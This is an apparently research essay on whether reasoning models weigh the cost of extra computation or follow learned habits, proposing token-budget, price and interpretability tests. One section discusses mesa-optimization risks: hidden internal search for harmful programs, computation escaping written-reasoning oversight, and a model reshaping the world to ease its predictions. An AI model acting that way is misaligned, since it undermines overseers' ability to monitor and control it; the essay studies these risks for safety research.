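Next-token prediction can reward a network for choosing which computation to perform. Suppose a network can compute only one of two features at a time. One lowers the loss on code by 0.02 and does nothing for prose, and the other does the reverse. If half the text is code and half is prose, always computing the same feature lowers the average loss by 0.01, while switching between them lowers it by 0.02. Training therefore favours switching, provided that the network can tell code from prose with little computation.

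A fixed rule such as "in code, compute the first feature" is enough to produce this gain. The network has the same depth and width on every text, in training and in use, so its limits never change in a way that would require a different rule. Prediction training can therefore produce variation and fit, but it does not train the network to respond to a penalty for using computation.

Once a model writes out its reasoning, it has to decide how much to compute. Next-token prediction teaches it to reason at the length people do, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that this may suit a model badly. A person may need three lines for a multiplication the model can do in one forward pass, then skip a step the model can't do without writing it down. The paper suggests having the model predict people whose strengths resemble its own, or people who are dividing a problem into parts that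 suit an AI. But both prompts make the model more likely to predict text written by an AI, which the paper wants to avoid because that AI could be malign.

### The case for habit

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. Dolan and Dayan (2013) explain in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that an action is goal-directed if it depends on knowing what it leads to and on wanting that outcome now. The usual test is to make the outcome worthless, for example by letting an animal eat a food until it wants no more. Goal-directed responses for that food then decline, while habitual ones continue. A comparable test for a network is to change the penalty for using computation.

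If the behavior is a learned habit, all the weighing of how much to compute happened during training, and the finished network only applies the resulting rules. It is easy to suggest such a rule for each case where the network has some control. A halting unit could run more loops on bigger inputs, and the Sokoban agent could avoid pushing a box while its plan is incomplete. A reasoning model could keep checking until its text looks like the end of a solution.

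Work on learned optimisation by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) also gives a general reason to expect habits. They argued that when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, it is usually better for training to do the optimising and leave the model with well-tuned heuristics. They expected a penalty on running time to strengthen this tendency, because applying a precomputed rule takes less time than weighing options. Penalties that push a network to use less computation therefore also make it less likely to work out for itself where to save. The argument is weaker for reasoning models, which may use thousands of tokens on a question, so using a few to decide how to proceed adds little.

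More direct evidence comes from tests where a choice should do better than a habit. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question had a stated point value, and one token budget covered the whole exam. To maximise its score, a model should favour questions that offer many points for the tokens they are likely to take.

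| Rank correlation of tokens used with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used much of the token budget on the early ones. On the longest exams, the five open models wrote no reasoning for about half the questions. When prompted to plan, the models spread their tokens more evenly but didn't favor the more valuable questions.

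The effect of difficulty also faded as the budget got tighter. Fan and colleagues conclude that models react to difficulty once they are working on a question, rather than deciding beforehand to give it more tokens. Wang similarly distinguishes between registering that a problem is hard and allocating more work to it. On visual puzzles, words such as "wait" and "hmm" were more common in the models' failed attempts than in successful attempts of the same length, but the models kept going despite these signs of trouble.

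Asking a model for a particular length also has a limited effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens on school mathematics questions when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Accuracy was about the same at every budget.

These failures count against a general ability to weigh costs and benefits, but they don't prove that the models act from habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that psychologists have established tests for goal-directed action but no comparable test that positively identifies habits. An action may therefore fail the tests for goal-directedness for some reason other than habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions will look like habits if an experiment doesn't reduce the value of the outcome enough.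 The exams could have a similar problem. If points had no bearing on reward in training, a model might ignore them even if it could weigh benefits that did. It might also misjudge how many tokens a question will take. To show that a network acts from habit, researchers would have to identify the rule it follows and show that it keeps following that rule where doing so no longer helps.

### The case for choice

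The opposite argument is that one general procedure can be easier to learn than many separate habits. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Training can apply a total amount of optimisation $P$, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. There are $N$ situations, each of which needs its own policy. If the network can apply $x$ bits of optimisation itself when it runs, and building in this ability takes $f(x)$ bits of training, each situation gets

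$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training supplies $P = 10{,}000$ bits, and building an optimiser that adds $x$ bits to each situation uses $f(x) = x^2$ of them. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 1,000 bits. The best optimiser adds 5 bits but raises the total only to 1,002.5, so learned habits do almost as well. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives each one 10 bits, while putting all of training into an optimiser makes $x = 100$ and gives each one 100 bits.

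When a network allocates computation, its situation combines a task, a stage of the work and a penalty for using more computation. A model trained on a few tasks with one penalty can learn a habit for each. If tasks, penalties and stakes all vary widely, a network that estimates the gain from more computation and compares it with the penalty can handle combinations that were not in its training. However, Hubinger and colleagues' toy model leaves out the computation needed to run the optimiser, and they acknowledge that it makes many questionable assumptions.

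Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in a different kind of learning. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, they trained transformers on tasks such as predicting draws from an urn, where each urn has its own mix of balls. Networks trained on only a few urns behaved as if they had memorised them and were working out which one the draws came from. When trained on many urns, the networks instead estimated the mix from the draws, which also works for new urns. The researchers explain the shift as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complex it is.

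Variety alone may not be enough, because at intermediate numbers of urns, longer training moved the networks from the general strategy back to memorisation. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), variety also had a strong effect. As training continued, test error rose with 10 training tasks but fell steadily with 100. If the allocation of computation follows the same pattern, a model might learn a general rule for weighing penalties on computation and later replace it with memorised responses to the penalties it sees most often.

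Networks can learn at least part of such a rule. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), a recurrent network chose between snacks after collecting noisy samples of each one's value. Every sample reduced its reward by 0.005, or by 0.12 if it switched to another snack. The network learned to sample the snacks it had examined least and, when there were three, to stop sampling the worst. Probes could decode its estimate of each snack's value and the precision of that estimate almost perfectly from the hidden state.

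A network needs this information to calculate the benefit of another sample, though the probes don't show that it made this calculation. The network also received its last reward as an input, which included the penalty for its last sample. But the penalty stayed the same throughout training on a task, so the network didn't need to learn to use it.

A network trained with a single penalty per token also need not learn how much extra computation helps. Suppose that 100 more tokens carry a penalty of 0.10 and would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.15 in one state and by 0.30 in another. The network should continue in both states, so training need not teach it to distinguish them. If the penalty rises to 0.20, the network should continue only in the second state, but a network that learned only whether to continue under the old penalty cannot distinguish that state from the first.

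*Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by giving an explicit penalty per token to a controller that decides whether to make further calls to language models. On a mathematics benchmark, a moderate penalty reduced the number of calls by 13% and left accuracy at about 80%. A high penalty saved another 16% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The controller responds to the penalty, but engineers built that penalty into the system. The choice reading needs evidence that a network has learned to do the same internally, by separately estimating the benefit of continuing and the penalty for it, then using both to decide whether to continue.

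### A difference of degree

Dolan and Dayan describe habitual and goal-directed control as probably two ends of a spectrum. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes one account in which people switch from habit to planning when the gain in accuracy outweighs the lost time and the use of limited mental resources. A system can therefore weigh whether to deliberate and still follow habits much of the time.

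The cases also differ in how much information the rule uses. ANIRA's early version sets its depth mainly from the size and shape of the problem, while its online version also uses how far the computation has progressed. Jensen's agent responds to whether its last imagined route reached the goal, and Ouro's halting unit learned from measured improvements in prediction. Each rule in this sequence is closer than the last to estimating the benefit of more computation.

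How a network handles cost distinguishes habit from choice more clearly. In every case where the network has some control, either training fixes the cost or the network receives it only as an instruction about how much to compute. A network could represent benefits in detail and still have a fixed cost built into its weights, so that it would be making a choice about benefits while following a habit about cost.

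### Why a predictor might have to manage its resources

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that using language models purely as predictors, for example to predict what a human researcher would write, is safer than building agents. One objection is that agents might perform better because they can plan how to use their time and attention. The paper replies that a model can plan its use of internal resources in the same way while its task remains prediction. It concludes that a competent predictor will be a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity", because it has to prioritise what it computes.

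"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, a network that needs to prioritise isn't necessarily a mesa-optimizer. An attention head picks out relevant tokens, and a Mixture-of-Depths router ranks tokens by a weighted sum, but both do so by applying weights fixed in training, without searching.

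The toy model provides some of the missing support, because it predicts that varied training tasks favour learned optimisers, and internet text is about as varied as a training task can be. Hubinger and colleagues also expected the ability to store intermediate results to favour learned optimisers, because it gives the model more time to finish a computation. Written reasoning provides such storage, so a learned optimiser is more likely to appear in a reasoning model than in a single forward pass.

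*Conditioning Predictive Models* also notes that the training loss counts every token, so a model has to use some capacity on synonyms and formatting that hardly matter to its users. The paper predicts that this will become less of a problem as the gains from such details run out. If the model can reallocate capacity for each prompt, a prompt that fixes the format would also free some capacity for the substance, but nobody has shown this in the cases here.

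### An internal search and an open boundary

*Conditioning Predictive Models* identifies two dangers in this kind of resource management. The first is that a model might use its resources well by searching for a program that solves the problem at hand, and the program it finds and runs might pursue harmful aims. The second is that a predictor has no objection to this result, even if it predicts exactly as intended, whereas an aligned agent would object and try to avoid it.

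The paper's main remedy is to have the model help audit itself for such searches. This works only if models can audit a search by the time they can run one. If the ability to search comes first, the paper suggests relying on written reasoning, so that no single forward pass is powerful enough to search over programs. The combined reasoning steps should then be able to oversee such a search before a single pass can perform it.

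The filler experiments are relevant to this second remedy. Filler lets a model do extra work in parallel, so written reasoning doesn't show everything the model computes. But filler adds no depth, which limits the kind of search a model could hide in it. None of the eight cases involves a search over programs. The Sokoban network comes closest to an internal search, but it looks for box routes, not procedures to run.

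The other danger is that a model treats the outside world as one of its resources, which could lead it to change the world to make its predictions easier or better. To avoid this, the model needs a correct boundary between itself and its surroundings. According to the paper, testing for this boundary from behaviour is very hard without deceiving the model about its situation. The paper expresses the hope that correct boundaries will be more natural for a network to learn, or that researchers will be able to check them by examining the network's internals.

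Pacing in Sokoban is a small, harmless example of an agent using the world to get more computation. The agent can do this without any concept of the world as a resource, as long as some actions give it computing time and it is rewarded for the results.

A model trained only to predict existing text lacks that incentive, because its outputs don't change the text it has to predict. Reinforcement learning removes this safeguard, and it is also the source of most penalties for taking longer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that this kind of training could lead a model to make its own decisions using the mechanisms it developed to predict people's decisions.

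## How strategic allocation could be detected

A test for strategic allocation must create conditions in which a network that weighs the benefits of computation against its downsides would behave differently from one that follows a learned habit. Most such tests require only token counts, but testing what inside the network causes the behavior also requires access to its hidden states.

### Hard problems and hopeless ones

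Researchers can start with tasks whose difficulty they can calculate, as Moosa and colleagues did to find out which features of a problem their halting units responded to. If a network's computation doesn't increase with difficulty, its variation probably reflects chance or style. Some of the problems should be unlike those in training, because a network may just reproduce the lengths it saw there. *Performative Thinking?* describes a small transformer that learned to write out the steps A* takes to solve a maze, so the number of steps A* needs exactly measures each maze's difficulty. The easiest mazes had no walls, and the training set contained none like them. The model found a valid path in only 5 of these 100 mazes, and on some of them it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

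On many tasks, harder problems also gain more from extra computation, so a network that responds to difficulty will look as if it responds to the gain. Researchers can separate the two with hard problems on which extra computation doesn't help. For example, they could write pairs of algebra problems that look equally difficult and delete a necessary equation from one problem in each pair. A model that responds to difficulty would reason at length about both, while one that estimates the gain would stop soon after detecting that an equation was missing. Researchers would also need to vary the length of the reasoning themselves to confirm that longer reasoning doesn't help on the incomplete problems. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) varied length by giving models the same question with five different instructions. Four ranged from answering in a single line to reasoning in roughly fifteen steps,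 and the fifth set no limit.

Existing results suggest that models are bad at giving up on questions they can't answer. In one typical condition of Fan and colleagues' exams, models used an average of 32% of their tokens on questions that they failed in a separate attempt with up to 40,960 tokens. A model that fails a question once might still solve it on another try, so the real waste is probably smaller. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) asked models to plan how many tokens to use on each question in a set. When none of the questions had an answer, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B still allotted tokens to nearly all of them. Across ten models, reasoning before planning raised the average share of unanswerable questions that models left out of their plans from 26% to 47%.

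### Adapting without a price

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) are more optimistic. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, they asked models which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. A model can check each possible pair against all the trials, or it can go through the trials one by one and eliminate the pairs that don't fit. The number of pairs grows from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. DeepSeek models shifted less, and Qwen models hardly at all, when the outcome depended on whether the two variables differed. The researchers expected elimination to narrow the options slowly under this rule.

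The researchers conclude that a rational use of resources can emerge without any reward for saving computation. The models' method seems to fit the problem, but the experiment never varied the incentive to save computation. A model could have learned from worked solutions which method people use for each kind of problem, and would then behave the same way.

### Changing the price

Retraining a network under different penalties for computation, as in the Sokoban experiment that lowered the penalty for waiting, shows which behavior training rewards. Testing how the trained network responds requires changing the penalty at run time.

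Some developers now train models to respond to a price. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose prompt contains an effort number $b$ between 1 and 100. During reinforcement learning, a response with $\ell$ reasoning tokens lost

$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}$$

from its reward. Here $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible deduction, and $k(b)$ sets the price, which falls as the effort number rises. If $\tau$ were 25, raising the effort from 50 to 75 would divide the price by about 2.7.

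Training tied each effort number to a penalty for longer reasoning, so the model can adjust its reasoning to different penalties without retraining. But it may have learned a typical length for each combination of effort number and question type. The formula also changes only the penalty and never the value of a correct answer, so the model didn't need to learn to weigh that value against the penalty. A stricter test would keep the effort number the same and change the value of a correct answer.

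The effect of an effort setting also depends on the model and the task. Hu and Wang found that it had little effect on the GPT-OSS models, but many of their problems needed only short reasoning. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 47 game-programming tasks. The model completed 7 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum, using an average of 37,699, 138,232 and 189,210 reasoning tokens per task. Although maximum effort didn't increase the number of completed tasks, it raised the share of individual checks that the programs passed. Whether that improvement justified about 51,000 more tokens per task depends on how token use is weighed against performance, which the effort setting doesn't specify.

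A shared token budget creates a tradeoff without an explicit penalty per token, because a token used on one question is unavailable for the others. Fan and colleagues gave models the same questions in different orders and with different point values. When the easiest questions came first and were worth the most, working through the exam in order was close to the best strategy, so this version alone could have made the models look strategic. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked largely in order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 points on average.

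A model can also fail such a test because it misjudges how many tokens a question needs, even if it would weigh correct estimates properly. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta gave 20 models half the tokens they had used to attempt every question in a set. On a scale where 0 is the result of attempting questions in random order and 1 is the best possible, the models' plans for using them scored an average of 0.10 when only the total budget was enforced. When each question's allotment was enforced too, they scored −0.60. Replacing the allotments with the number of tokens each question had actually taken, plus 20%, closed 89% of the gap. An equal split closed 57%. Researchers could therefore run the price test twice, once as usual and once with the expected gain from further reasoning stated in the prompt. If a model stops at the right point only in the second version, it can weigh gain against price but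 lacks a good estimate of the gain.

### Free computation and removed incentives

The Sokoban agent paced less when it was given thinking steps that did not count against it, and a similar test would work for a reasoning model. Researchers could insert 2,000 tokens of the model's own earlier reasoning, without counting them against it, and measure how many more it writes. A model that reasons only as long as the gain justifies the extra tokens should write fewer, whereas a habit such as checking every answer twice would continue. A survey by Hu and colleagues cites findings that models sometimes discard a correct answer supplied in the prompt and resume thinking. Resuming can be sensible if the answer might be wrong, so the test should use reasoning whose reliability the model has some way to judge.

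Researchers can also retrain a network without the suspected incentive, as myopic training does for pre-caching. *To Think or Not to Think* instead reversed an incentive, training models with the reward $y - L/L_{\max}$ or $y + L/L_{\max}$, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the length of the reasoning. The second formula rewards longer reasoning whether or not it helps. The paper reports that the effects did not fit the usual assumption that harder questions should get more tokens. Such experiments can identify which incentive produces a behaviour, but not what determines when the trained network stops reasoning.

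### A worked experiment

The following experiment would combine several of these tests on one reasoning model. Its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

Researchers first measure how much further reasoning improves accuracy. They let the model reason about a question with no penalty for token use, truncate the reasoning at every 1,000 tokens, and have the model answer many times from each truncation point, as Guan and colleagues did. Suppose accuracy is 30% with no reasoning, then 55%, 70%, 78%, 82% and 83% after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. Successive blocks of 1,000 tokens then add 25, 15, 8, 4 and 1 percentage points.

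Researchers would need to sample more than one answer at each point where they cut the reasoning short. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found that stopping at random points changed answers from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, more often than random sampling variation would explain. Researchers should also use one set of samples to choose the best stopping point and another to measure its accuracy, since the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high.

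The prompt then states the rules, for example that a correct answer earns 100 points and every 1,000 tokens of reasoning lose 6. If $A(n)$ is the accuracy after $n$ thousand tokens, $V$ is the value of a correct answer and $c$ is the price per thousand tokens, the best stopping point is

$$n^* = \arg\max_n\ \big[V A(n) - c\,n\big]$$

With $V = 100$ and $c = 6$, the expected score is 58 points after 2,000 tokens, 60 after 3,000 and 58 after 4,000, so a model that weighs the gain in accuracy against the token penalty should stop at about 3,000. The table also includes other values of $c$, a higher reward $V$ for a correct answer, and an equally hard question on which accuracy stays at 5% at every length. The habit in the third column is a typical length for each value of $c$.

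| Rules and question (invented numbers) | Best stopping point | Tokens used by a habit | Tokens used by a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 2, correct answer worth 100 | 4,000 | 3,900 | 4,100 |
| Price 6, correct answer worth 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 | 2,900 |
| Price 20, correct answer worth 100 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Price 20, correct answer worth 400 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| Price 6, correct answer worth 100, hopeless question | 0 | 3,600 | 400 |

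A model with this habit passes the first three conditions, the only ones a simple price test would include. It fails when the value of a correct answer rises, because it responds only to the price. It also fails on the hopeless question, though even a model that chooses well uses some tokens there, since it has to reason a little to find out that the question is hopeless.

If training included many combinations of price and value, the model may have memorised a length for each. Researchers could test for this by stating the price in a made-up currency and giving an exchange rate, or by awarding points for each token instead of deducting them. In the second test, a model that weighs the rules should write more, but one that has learned to be brief whenever a prompt mentions points and tokens would still write less.

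The number of points deducted per token has to suit the model. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 gained about 3.2 percentage points of accuracy from every 500 tokens early on, but that more reasoning lowered accuracy beyond 12,000 tokens. If a correct answer earns 100 points, early reasoning is worthwhile only when the deduction is below about 6.4 points per 1,000 tokens. These figures are averages across problems of varying difficulty. Gains on easy problems ran out after about 1,500 tokens, while accuracy on the hardest kept improving up to about 8,000, so the best stopping point should be calculated from each question's own curve of accuracy against tokens.

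None of the studies of budgets, effort settings or point values described here both stated a price per token in the prompt and compared the model's stopping point with a measured curve.

### The price sentence needs a control

Adding almost any text to a prompt can shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put irrelevant material, including passages from Shakespeare, before a problem, or presented the problem alongside or after an unrelated one. Reasoning became up to 74% shorter. A few hundred extra tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. A sentence about prices could have the same effect even if the model made no use of its content, so a test should compare prompts that differ only in the price stated.

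Another of their experiments suggests a tighter control. They took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite them under different prompts. It ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with the problem alone, 26% with 128 irrelevant tokens in front, and 46% with 16,000. Researchers could do the same with prices by giving the model an identical partial response under each price and recording how often it stops. Differences in what the model wrote earlier then could not explain the result. In the example, a model that has written 2,000 tokens should continue at a price of 6 and stop at a price of 20, unless a correct answer is worth 400.

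### Steering the estimate of gain

To test the internal cause, researchers need a hidden state that represents the gain from further reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that probes can detect when more reasoning is unlikely to change the answer, and that a single probe worked well across tasks. These probes are close to what the experiment needs, but a changed answer can be worse than the original. Researchers could train a better probe to predict the gain itself, using the accuracy curves from the truncated responses.

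Suppose the model has written 3,000 tokens and the next 1,000 would add 4 points to its score. It should continue if the penalty for those tokens is 2 points and stop if it is 6 or 20. Researchers then steer the model along the probe's direction until the predicted gain rises from 4 points to 10. If the model compares this estimate with the penalty, it should now continue at a penalty of 6, while still continuing at 2 and stopping at 20. If the direction only makes the end-of-thinking marker less likely, steering should lengthen the reasoning at every penalty.

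| Price | Chance of stopping soon, no steering | Steering that only suppresses the marker | Steering that raises the estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 6 | 80% | 35% | 12% |
| 20 | 95% | 72% | 94% |

In the third column of these invented figures, steering divides the odds of stopping by about 7.4 at every price. The drop in percentage points is still largest at a price of 6, because a 10% chance has little room to fall and the same change in odds lowers a 95% chance by fewer points than an 80% chance. Researchers should therefore compare changes in the odds, which are the same at every price in the third column but concentrated at a price of 6 in the last column.

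Activation patching can test whether a model weighs the price of computation against the value of a correct answer. Researchers could copy the hidden states at the price from a run with a price of 20 into a run with a price of 2. If the model then stops as it would at 20, its later computation uses that information. If the model weighs price against value, also patching in the states for a correct answer worth 1,000 instead of 100 should cancel the change, because it restores the original ratio. A model that only stops earlier when the price is high would respond to the first patch but not the second.

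### How the evidence can mislead

A probe can learn a task that the network doesn't perform. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict it from the hidden states. A probe could only do well by memorising which label went with which word. They proposed judging a probe by how much better it does on the real task than on this control. To apply this control to a probe that predicts the gain from reasoning, researchers could write many questions from each of a few hundred templates and assign every template a random gain. If a probe can predict the random gains almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence that the network computes an estimate of the gain.

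Style is another confounder. *Beyond the Opening* found that forcing a model to start with "Okay" instead of "To" lengthened its reasoning, so a price could shorten the reasoning just by changing the first word. Researchers can check this by forcing the same opening at every price. If the response to price disappears, most of it came from the opening. But the model might have used its first word to choose how long to reason, as the model with three thinking modes does, so researchers would need to repeat the test at later points in the reasoning.

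A model's stated reasons may also leave out what shortened its reasoning. In experiments by Rodionov and colleagues, irrelevant text came up in the reasoning only in passing, usually when the model dismissed it. Yet when a long irrelevant passage preceded the problem, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12% shorter before the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it. The text seems to have reduced checking, though the model never gave it as a cause. A model could also write "more thinking isn't worth the points" at the end of reasoning that it would have ended anyway. Researchers can test for this by deleting that sentence, or replacing it with its opposite, and seeing whether the model still stops.

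### What better interpretability tools would add

The steering test requires researchers to guess which quantity the network represents. If it fails, the network may have no estimate of the gain, or it may have one in a form the probe did not detect. Tools that break hidden states down into features, without researchers choosing a label first, could reveal quantities nobody thought to look for. These tools are still incomplete, which is why Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had a plan in about half of their poems.

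Better tools would also need to trace causes across long stretches of text. A decision to stop after 3,000 tokens could depend on a price in the prompt, a failed check at token 1,800 and a candidate answer at token 2,600. Most of the patching experiments on language models traced information over a sentence or a few lines. A method that covered a whole response could show whether the model combines information about the price and the expected gain before it stops, and which part of the network compares them.

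The comparison between the penalty for further computation and the expected gain from it is the hardest part to find and would be the strongest evidence. A network could represent both quantities but decide when to stop based on something else, such as how much its text resembles the end of a solution. If researchers found the components that combine the two estimates, they could disable those components and leave the estimates intact. The model should then solve problems as well as before at any fixed length, but no longer adjust the length to the penalty.
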